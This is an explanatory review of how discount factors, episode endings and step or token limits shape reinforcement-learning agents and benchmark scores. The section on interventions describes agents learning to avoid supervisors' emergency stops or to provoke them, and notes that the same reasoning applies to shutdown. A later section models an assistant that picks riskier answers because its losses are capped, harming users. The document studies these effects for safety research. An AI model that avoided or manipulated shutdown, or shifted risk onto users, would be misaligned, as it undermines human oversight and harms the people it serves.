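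| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023, Phi-4 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| AMC 2023, Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
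| AIME 2025, Phi-4 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 14B | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Minerva, Phi-4 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Minerva, Qwen2.5 14B | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Olympiad, Phi-4 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Olympiad, Qwen2.5 14B | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 points. The gains on AMC and AIME are uncertain because these contest sets are small. Phi-4's gain on AIME, for example, amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems.

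This success is partly due to searching for a γ that preserved training accuracy, so the table shows what a well-tuned discount can do. When Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for another model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, lower values reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

Discounting also needed safeguards. Ayoub and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Where shorter answers would have left the discounted model with less training data, they equalized the amount of data, for example by giving that model more attempts. They discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

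Chen and colleagues studied a task closer to ordinary agent work. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to answer research questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. The agent was trained first on example runs and then by reinforcement learning with at most 32 turns per question. Its only reward was for a correct final answer, discounted at γ = 0.995 per turn. They compared it with an agent trained without the discount using GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

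The discounted agent averaged 18.04 turns, 5.7% fewer than the undiscounted agent's 19.13. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1% with the discount and 48.3% without it. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, Xbench-DeepSearch, where accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Accuracy fell from 38.3% to 37.3% on BrowseComp, which needs the most interaction, and from 45.6% to 45.2% on the Chinese version. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance.

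Before reinforcement learning, the agent averaged only 16.45 turns per run and 45.5% accuracy. Reinforcement learning made it search longer and answer more accurately, so shorter runs were not better in general. The discount offset part of the increase in length.

### ProCredit and the harder tasks

Ma and colleagues found that discounting did considerable damage when they trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent carries out a user's request through tool calls. Executable checks then test the final state. A request to move one alarm and switch off two others, for example, could have one check per alarm.

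The agents trained on 90 tasks, with up to 50 turns each. A complete success earned a reward of 1. Each turn also earned a reward equal to half the change in the fraction of checks passed, so agents could receive rewards before the end of a task. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks completed, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs.

| Model size | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
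|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

Removing the discount from ProCredit raised completion by about 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13 at 35B. These gains are uncertain, especially at 4B, because each setting had only three runs and the results varied widely between them. But GiGPO showed a similar pattern when Ma and colleagues gave it the same rewards. Removing its discount changed almost nothing at 4B but added 5.5 points at 9B and 17.4 at 35B. At the two larger sizes, discounted ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO, which had completion rates of 72.8% and 75.0%.

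Ma and colleagues explain the loss with a proposition they call the length tax. Take an attempt and insert one turn that leaves the environment unchanged. Let D be the discounted value, seen from some earlier turn, of all the rewards that come after the insertion. Each of those rewards now arrives one turn later and shrinks by another factor of γ, so D becomes γD. The earlier turn loses

$$D - \gamma D = (1-\gamma)\,D$$

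At γ = 0.95, each added turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards by 5%. At γ = 0.995 the reduction is 0.5%, and at γ = 1 there is none.

Discounting penalizes an added turn equally whether it repeats an earlier query for no reason or looks up something the agent needs. Neither changes the environment. A useful lookup can still outweigh the penalty by turning failures into successes, but this benefit doesn't show up in a group where every attempt succeeds. In such a group, an attempt that skipped the lookup and guessed correctly would usually get the most credit.

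Ma and colleagues examined 456 groups of successful attempts from the discounted training runs. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups, depending on model size. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts without discounting (γ = 1), that share was 5% to 16%.

They also sorted the test tasks by how often an agent trained with GRPO solved them, and reported turns and success for the two smaller models.

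| Model and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the losses are mainly on medium and hard tasks, while success on easy ones hardly changes. That fits the 4B model, but the 9B model also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks. It lost the most points on medium tasks and the largest share of its successes, about half, on hard ones.

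### Whether the agents needed the turns they lost

These results are compatible if discounting removed redundant steps in some settings and necessary ones in others. In the guessing game, most of a counting agent's guesses are redundant by design. With discounting, the 4B model used about three fewer turns per easy AppWorld task and its success rate fell by less than one point, so the lost turns were almost all redundant. The 9B model used seven fewer turns per hard task and lost about half its successes, so at least some of those turns were probably necessary.

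On hard tasks, the 9B model's longer runs were better even by the discounted score, yet training at γ = 0.95 produced the shorter ones. At that discount, the 7.1 extra turns are worth taking if they multiply the chance of success by more than 1.44, and they doubled it. On easy tasks, the 2.4 extra turns multiplied it by only 1.07, less than the 1.13 needed. This check is rough because the turn counts include failed runs and the score leaves out the rewards for partial progress.

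The agent probably learned to take fewer turns on tasks it could already solve, and then did the same on hard ones. One of Ma and colleagues' variants supports this explanation. It discounted the turn-level credit only in groups where every attempt succeeded, but the 9B model still took fewer turns on hard tasks (28.1 instead of 31.2), and its success rate on them fell from 19.4% to 15.4%. The same variant made almost no difference to the 4B model.

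The strength of the discount also matters. In a 30-turn success, the first turn receives 86% of the final reward at Chen and colleagues' γ of 0.995, but only 23% at 0.95. Ma and colleagues tested only 1 and 0.95, the default in GiGPO, so the AppWorld results don't show that a mild discount would do harm. The maths results don't show that a default value is safe, because Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value that preserved accuracy.

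Training on AppWorld with several discount factors between 0.95 and 1 would help separate these explanations. A more direct test of redundancy would be to remove individual lookups from successful undiscounted runs on hard tasks, then let the agent continue from there and see whether it still finishes. None of these studies reports either experiment.

### Less noise for some bias

A developer who wants the highest undiscounted total reward may still train with γ below 1, because discounting reduces noise in the estimated returns, and this can outweigh the bias it adds.

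Suppose an agent earns a reward at each of 1,000 steps, and each reward has independent noise with a variance of 1. The undiscounted return has a variance of 1,000. At γ = 0.99 the variance is about 50, so the standard deviation falls from 32 to 7. But discounting also introduces bias. If the average reward is 1 per step, the discounted return is about 100 instead of 1,000, and the agent learns almost nothing about consequences several hundred steps away.

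In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent planning with a model of its environment estimated from little data can find a better policy by using a lower γ than the one used to evaluate the policy. Planning far ahead lets the agent fit its policy to errors in the model, much as a complicated curve can fit the noise in a few data points. The best γ for planning rises as the agent gets more data.

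*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes a method meant to avoid the bias. It keeps a low γ for stable training but learns a substitute reward, chosen so that the best policy under discounting also earns the highest undiscounted total on the original task. Lefebvre and Durand argued in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) that a short planning horizon can help especially when an agent sees only part of the state. Language-model agents usually have such a partial view.

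The argument that discounting reduces noise is weaker when the only reward comes at the end, because there are no noisy intermediate rewards to shrink. If all attempts have the same length, γ shrinks the useful signal and the noise at a given turn by the same factor. If attempts differ in length, discounting gives different returns to successes that would otherwise earn the same return.

A low γ can also leave the first steps with too little credit to learn from. *Back to the Definition* (2026) compares values of γ from 0.8 to 0.99 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increased the score from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, although the WebShop score dipped slightly at 0.95. These results favour a long horizon, but they don't show whether some discounting is better than none, because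 the comparison doesn't include γ = 1.

Ma and colleagues' results give no consistent sign that discounting made their agents easier to train, even though the agents earned intermediate rewards and a discount could therefore have steadied training. With ProCredit, final results varied more between runs at γ = 0.95 than at γ = 1 for all three model sizes. With GiGPO, they varied less at 4B and 35B and slightly more at 9B. Variation between three finished runs is only an indirect measure of noise during training.

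## What the end of an episode does to an agent's best behaviour

Even without discounting, an agent's best policy depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose an agent that runs a machine can service it once, at any step. Servicing the machine reduces the agent's total reward by 1 but adds 0.3 in every later step.

The standard way to find the best policy is backward induction. It starts at the last step, where there is no future to consider, and finds the best action there. The value of that action then helps determine the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If n steps remain after the current one and the agent has not yet serviced the machine, the best total it can still achieve is

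$$V(n) = \max\left(-1 + 0.3\,n,\; V(n-1)\right), \qquad V(0) = 0$$

The first term is the value of servicing now and the second is the value of waiting.

| Steps left after this one | Service now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | Wait |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | Wait |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | Service |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Service |

Servicing the machine raises the total score only if at least four steps remain afterward. In a four-step test, an agent that services the machine immediately has only three steps left to benefit from it and scores −0.1, while an agent that never services it scores 0. In a 50-step test, the first agent scores 13.7 and the second scores 0. If the machine will run for years after the test, the four-step test ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

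A longer test shrinks this problem but doesn't remove it. If a second machine needs servicing at step 47 of 50, only three steps remain, so the best policy is not to service it. The agent neglects maintenance in the last four steps of any test, which is 8% of a 50-step test and all of a four-step one.

There is no such end effect when rewards are discounted but the episode has no time limit. The service is then worth doing at any step if 0.3γ/(1−γ) is greater than 1, which is true for any γ above about 0.77.

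### Agents that cannot see the clock

Under a fixed time limit, the best action depends on both the time left and the state of the machine. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) show what happens when the agent can't observe the time left.

The simplest example has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to jump at the last step. With a limit of 10 steps, this earns 1, while jumping immediately earns 1 − 9 = −8. State A looks the same at every step, so an agent that doesn't know how many steps remain can't tell when to jump, and its best policy is to stay in A and earn nothing.

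In another example, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward with 80% probability, but has a 10% probability of causing a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit.

Backward induction shows that overtaking, the dangerous action, is the better choice only when time is about to run out. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue with probability 0.5. With two steps left, the agent can stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car has not moved, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking immediately succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, assuming that overtaking leaves the car in place 10% of the time.

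Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risk to it. Those without it learned a fixed mix of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and the mix varied between training runs.

Hiding the remaining time from an agent also makes learning harder. The same state is followed by a lot of reward early in an episode and very little near the end, so an agent that can't tell how much time is left learns an average that is wrong for both. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed equally well at first, but then the one without the remaining time stopped improving. Better agents fell over less and reached the time limit more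 often, so they encountered more of these conflicting returns. At γ = 1, where the conflicts are larger, training without the remaining time often failed badly.

The clock also produced behaviour that only makes sense at the end of an episode. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that saw the clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is the best policy for a 300-step task because it gains distance, but a robot that had to keep going would then fall.

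Hiding the remaining time from an agent doesn't always do much harm. Pardo and colleagues note that agents can manage without it if they rarely reach the time limit, if γ is small, or if something they observe, such as the distance covered, reveals the time. A language-model agent can usually see its own history and count its turns, but it can work out the time left only if it also knows the limit, either from training or from a deadline stated in the prompt.

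### Termination and truncation in the value update

Developers often want a policy for an open-ended task but train in short episodes, because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations. The cut-off is then a truncation, so the learning algorithm should still count the estimated value of the next state. In symbols, the target y for the current state's value is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

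Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and v̂(s′) is the current estimate of its value.

For example, suppose a task has a single state and gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99 the true value is 100. Now suppose the developer trains in 50-step episodes and mistakenly marks every cut-off as a termination. One update in 50 then has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99v, and the estimate settles where

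$$v = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{49}{50}\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 33.6$$

Without the error, the agent would have learned this value with γ ≈ 0.97. The error has cut its effective horizon from 100 steps to about 34, although the developer never changed the discount factor. With 300-step episodes, the estimate would be about 75.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the effect on behaviour in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move costs 1, staying still costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. They trained three agents:

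- The agent that saw the clock went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed still. This is the best policy for a three-step task.
- The agent that continued to estimate future value at the cut-off learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, which is the best policy without a limit.
- The standard agent, which had no clock and treated the cut-off as a termination, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't reach it in time. This is wrong for both tasks.

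The standard agent goes wrong because value spreads from cells within reach of a goal to cells that are too far away. Pardo and colleagues' formula gives a cell four moves from the larger goal a value of about 12, although an agent starting there could not reach the goal in a three-step episode.

The correction also worked on larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in episodes of at most 300 steps and tested it for up to a million. The agent that estimated value beyond the cut-off learned to hop for the full million steps, or about two hours, and far outperformed standard PPO. They had similar success with an agent that pushes a cube to a series of targets, trained in 50-step episodes and tested in 1,000-step ones. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) call the correction the "infinite bootstrap" trick and count it among the design choices that can make results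 in simulated locomotion hard to interpret.

The correction is only as good as the value estimate at the cut-off. If training never reaches the situations that would come later, the estimate is a guess, which is why Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, need an alternative because they are training the value estimate from scratch and have nothing to fill the gap with. They let the episode run past its usual limit until discounting has made the missing rewards negligible. If rewards are at most r_max per step and the acceptable error is τ, the number of extra steps is

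$$\frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and an acceptable error of 1, the method needs about 460 extra steps. With γ = 0.999 it needs about 6,900, so it becomes slow when the agent looks far ahead.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real ending as a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent can take the last corner so fast that it would crash just after the line, because nothing after the line matters. If it counts as a truncation, the agent drives as though the race continued, which is safer but slower. Either treatment can be right, depending on whether the car is needed afterwards.

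### When an intervention counts as the end

The distinction matters for safety when a person can stop the agent. An emergency stop looks like a termination because it depends on what the agent is doing, not on how much time has passed. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found that treating an emergency stop as a termination can ruin training.

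The method starts with a policy that has learned the task imperfectly by imitating demonstrations. A simulated supervisor watches and ends the episode when the policy does something unacceptable. The method then fine-tunes the policy with a reward of −1 for every intervention and a second term that keeps it close to the original.

One experiment isolated the effect of the ending by setting the intervention penalty to zero in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. The policy then had nothing to learn from and should have stayed the same. But because the algorithm treated each intervention as the end of the episode, the policy changed to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed.

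Pronovost and colleagues' explanation is that an early ending cuts off all the rewards the policy could still have collected, including those for staying close to the original policy, and that this loss outweighs everything else. Suppose the algorithm estimates that the next state is worth 20, with γ = 0.99. The targets for a step with no other reward are then:

| What happens at this step | Penalty of 1 | No penalty |
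|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Intervention, treated as truncation | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| Intervention, treated as termination | −1 | 0 |

With truncation, an intervention lowers the agent's return by exactly the penalty that the developer chose, but with termination it lowers the return by 20.8. Removing the penalty would only reduce that loss to 19.8. The same calculation would apply to a shutdown.

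Termination can also benefit the agent. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent expects to need 20 more, the next state is worth about −20, and termination lets the agent avoid that penalty. The agent would then have a reason to provoke the supervisor into ending the episode. So an ending that developers regard as neutral is a punishment when the expected future rewards are positive and a reward when they are negative.

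Pronovost and colleagues recommend treating interventions as truncations. This removes the unintended penalty, but a policy can still avoid interventions without doing the task. When the supervisor stepped in only if the lander descended too fast near the ground, a policy trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. In another comparison on Lunar Lander, training only to avoid interventions reached a success rate of 62%, while the method that also kept the policy close to the original reached 99%.

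The zero-penalty experiment used one game, one training method and a program as the supervisor. It shows that termination alone can teach an agent to avoid interventions, but not how often this would happen with human supervisors or language-model agents.

### Episode length as a clue to the reward

The end of an episode can also reveal what the agent is supposed to learn. This matters in reward learning and imitation learning, where an algorithm has to infer the goal from human feedback or demonstrations.

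The documentation for imitation, a software library for such algorithms, warns against episodes of variable length. Two popular test environments show the problem. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it drives a car up a hill and the episode ends when the car reaches the top.

Suppose a reward-learning algorithm has learned nothing about the task and gives the agent 0.5 points at every step, whatever the agent does. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so dropping it after 20 steps earns 10 points and balancing it for 200 steps earns 100. The agent therefore learns to balance the pole. A reward of -0.5 at every step would instead teach it to drop the pole as fast as possible. In MountainCar, where the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, the same negative reward would teach the agent to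 get there quickly. In both environments, the algorithm only needs to get the sign of the reward right, because the rule for ending the episode already separates good behaviour from bad.

Some algorithms have a built-in bias towards one sign of reward. The documentation for the imitation library cites a result by Kostrikov and colleagues that GAIL, an imitation learning method, reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. A comparison of two algorithms may therefore show only which one favours the sign that suits the test. Kostrikov and colleagues also proposed a correction for this bias, but the library's developers point out that it lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally instead of removing it.

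They recommend episodes of fixed length. A CartPole episode would then continue after the pole has fallen, so a constant reward would add up to the same total for every policy. By default, the library does not allow GAIL and two similar methods to be trained on episodes of variable length. It doesn't check this for methods that learn from individual steps, because they receive no information about episode length.

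Training is slower with fixed-length episodes than with episodes that end once the outcome is settled, because the agent spends more time in situations where its actions no longer matter. The information leaked by ending an episode early is also a less serious problem when it reveals little about the goal. If a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the robot can learn from the ending to stay upright, but it learns nothing about the cube.

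### Losses that end the episode

The end of an episode can cut off part of a loss as well as future rewards. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the episode ends. If an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, only 10 counts against the agent, and the person it works for may have to bear the other 90.

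The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the total falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. With one round left and a budget of 10, the three options compare as follows.

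| Action | Possible results | True expected value | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent counts both possible losses as −10. It therefore values the moderate answer at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the detailed one at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It chooses the detailed answer, which could do five times as much damage. In the last round, it makes this choice whenever its budget is below 50.

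With more rounds to come, the agent also has a reason to protect its budget, since it earns nothing after the conversation ends. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove results for three situations:

- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest true expected value. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget, the agent chooses the action most likely to keep it going, even if that action earns less, provided the advantage in survival is large enough. They argue informally that the required advantage shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.
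- With a small budget near the end, the agent chooses the action with the best possible gains and ignores how bad the losses could be.

The same agent with the same rewards can therefore look reckless in a short test and overcautious in a long one. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer at low budgets once the horizon passes a threshold between 100 and 200 rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a simpler problem. The player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds and losses capped at the player's money, starting with gold gives an average final total of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time gives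 $11. Starting with gold and then switching to silver gives $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $10.

Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game, as the theory predicts. When prompted to answer quickly without thinking, they chose silver in the three-round game too. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games.

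Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and the published answers are another reason for caution. The prompt does not specify whether a player who loses $10 with only $1 owes the other $9. If the debt counts, silver is the right choice in both games, so the models that chose it in the short game may have read the rules differently. In its calculations, Gemini 2.5 Pro capped its losses in the three-round game but counted the full $10 in the ten-round game, so its switch from gold to silver doesn't show that it responded to the longer horizon.

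Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome has no effect in this model, because an agent that can lose only 10 loses the same amount whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead propose rewarding the results of an action that can never lead to the bad outcome. In the last round of the assistant example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make asking for more detail the agent's best choice. Rewarding the moderate answer is harder, because the person setting the rewards sees only the results, and a satisfied user could also have received the detailed answer.

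In the example, this remedy gives up an answer with a true expected value of 4.5 for a question worth 1, so it makes sense only if avoiding the worst outcome matters more than the average. Where evaluators can record the whole loss in the agent's score, doing so is simpler, because the agent would then prefer the moderate answer, worth 7, to the one worth 4.5. The model assumes that the agent never experiences more than its budget, which rules this out.

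They also propose having the agent plan over a longer horizon. The number of extra steps required is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and the risky action. If the two actions are almost equally likely to end the episode, the horizon must be much longer before the agent changes its choice. A longer horizon also does not change the last round, so an agent that reaches it with a small budget will still take the risk.

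## How step, token and time limits change benchmark scores

A benchmark usually reports an agent's success rate at one limit, which is a single point on the curve of success rate against limit. A table with three rows can show the whole curve for the fast route (5 steps, 80% success) and the careful route (20 steps, 95% success).

| Episode limit | Fast route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 steps | 0% | 0% |
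| 5 to 19 steps | 80% | 0% |
| 20 steps or more | 80% | 95% |

At a limit of 15 steps, the fast agent leads by 80 points. At 20 steps, the careful agent leads by 15.

Evaluators can often get the curve of score against step limit without extra runs. They run each agent with a generous limit, record the step at which it finishes each task, and count how many runs had finished by any earlier step. This count is accurate only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the shorter limit, so the method works best when the agent doesn't know the limit. It can't be used to find scores for limits longer than the one in the test.

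The ranking also depends on the unit of the limit. Suppose the fast route takes five steps of 1,000 tokens each, and the careful route adds 15 short checks of 100 tokens each. The fast route then takes 5,000 tokens, and the careful route takes 20 steps and 6,500 tokens. The fast agent wins under a limit of 15 steps, but the careful agent wins under a limit of 7,000 tokens. A limit in minutes can change the ranking again, because time spent waiting for a slow website or a test suite also counts.

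### Runs that hit the limit

When an agent runs out of steps, evaluators don't learn whether it would have finished the task. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Suppose that, of 100 runs with a limit of 30 steps, 60 succeed, 15 fail before reaching the limit and 25 are still going when they reach it. The benchmark score is 60%. With a longer limit, the same agent could score anywhere from 60% to 85%.

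Censoring also matters when runs stop at different points, for example because a token limit ends some early. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts. Four succeed by step 10, two run out of tokens at step 10, and two of the remaining four succeed by step 20. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 60%. Treating their outcomes after step 10 as unknown gives an estimate of 70%. Half of the four runs that continued succeeded, so three of the six that had not succeeded by step 10 would be expected to do so by step 20. This estimate assumes that the interrupted runs were as likely to succeed as those that continued, which is doubtful if agents use more tokens when they are stuck.

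Logs can help show which assumption is closer to the truth. In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of a research agent with a planner and several specialised sub-agents, and counted 310 cases in which it reached the step limit. In many of these, it was repeating a failed action with the same parameters. An agent in such a loop would probably fail at any limit.

The number of timeouts is still a poor measure of ability. Pei and colleagues' method, SCOPE, writes guidelines from the agent's own logs and adds them to its prompt. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools, they compared different places for the guidelines:

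| Where the guidelines go | Tasks solved | Times the agent hit the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.7% | 255 |
| User prompt (the message with the task) | 41.2% | 130 |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 46.1% | 227 |

The version that solved the most tasks hit the limit far more often than the one with guidelines in the user prompt. An agent can avoid timeouts by giving up early without solving the task, and Pei and colleagues suspect that these guidelines made the agent follow instructions too strictly and stop before it had explored enough.

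### When a longer limit changes the order

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects of the limit. Agents look at pictures of a scene and reproduce it in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The benchmark has five tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The main test allows 30 to 80 steps, depending on the task, and the eleven systems averaged between 38.6 and 50.2.

Zhao and colleagues then scored the agents' work at checkpoints from 10 to 150 steps. Average scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between the first and last checkpoints, depending on the system, and the ranking of the systems changed. Even the smallest gain is larger than the 11.6-point gap between first and last place in the main test.

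Most of the gain came from one task, in which the agent must find the position from which a picture was taken. The agent can place a virtual camera, render the view, compare it with the picture and adjust, so extra steps keep producing useful feedback. Scores on this task rose by 51.3 points on average, with gains ranging from 15.7 points for one system to 79.2 for another. Since no score can be below zero, the average score at 150 steps was at least 51.3, while the best system in the main test, which allowed 30 steps, scored 34.5 on this task. The 30-step results therefore give little indication of which system is best at this task when given more steps.

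Some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Each system attempted each case only once, and the top three in the main test were within 1.5 points of each other. When Zhao and colleagues resampled the cases, the leading system came first only 64% of the time. But the systems' gains on the camera task differed by far too much to be due to chance, since with 100 scenes the sampling error of a system's score in the main test is only about 2 to 3 points.

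On another task, the step limit made almost no difference. The agent sees a closed object, such as a cabinet, and a series of pictures in which its doors or drawers open and close. It has to reproduce the movement. Scores changed by −3.0 to +6.1 points between 10 and 150 steps. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it gives substantial credit for an object that doesn't move. The score falls by one point per centimetre of error in the part with the largest error. If a drawer should travel 40 centimetres, an agent that leaves it shut can still score 60. In the main test, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro moved only 13 of 391 movable parts and scored 59.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 moved 255 and scored 63.7. A flat curve can therefore mean that progress on the task has little effect on the score.

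Across the eleven systems, those that used a larger share of their allowed steps tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Claude Opus and GPT 5.4 Medium scored almost the same, 48.9 and 48.7, though they used 83% and 33% of their steps. The correlation doesn't show that extra steps lower scores, because it compares different systems, and a weaker one may need more steps to reach the same result. The checkpoint curves are better evidence of what extra steps do, because they follow the same system over time.

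RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, shows the same kind of crossing between people and AI agents. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The hours could be split between several attempts, so the gains came partly from retrying. These crossing points don't describe current agents, but reporting only the two-hour result or only the 32-hour result would have badly misled readers about the agents of the time.

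### When scores level off

In other benchmarks, a moderate limit is enough to reach nearly the full score. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on short research projects. The agent must find scientific papers, read values from their figures and tables, and answer a series of questions that build on each other. An episode counts as a success only if every answer is correct.

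Dong and colleagues compared limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls per question. Success rates rose between 5 and 10 calls but hardly at all between 10 and 15. Failures due to the limit dropped sharply between 5 and 10 calls and only slightly after that, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

Part of the reason is that the agent must answer the last question from memory, with all tools switched off, by combining evidence it has already collected. A higher limit on tool calls can help on that question only indirectly, by letting the agent collect better evidence earlier. GPT-5.2, the best model, answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the final ones. Its success rate was 39.6%, and without an improvement on the last question it could not have exceeded 59.4%, even if every earlier answer had been correct. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last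 question, success rates rose substantially.

A tight limit lowers scores more in a test that groups questions into episodes than in one with separate questions. Suppose the limit causes the agent to miss 5% of questions it could otherwise have answered. If an episode has five questions and these misses are independent, the limit causes at least one miss in 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of episodes.

In *ESI-BENCH*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve for agents that explore simulated rooms to answer questions about them. For example, an object that appears to be inside a glass container may be behind it, and the agent has to move to find out. Hong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 with limits from 5 to 50 steps. Accuracy rose quickly up to 15 steps, began to level off between 15 and 20, and was nearly flat after 30, which they chose as the benchmark's limit.

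This supports the limit for Gemini 3.1, but the benchmark also applies it to GPT-5, for which there is no such curve. A model that explores more slowly could still be improving at step 30.

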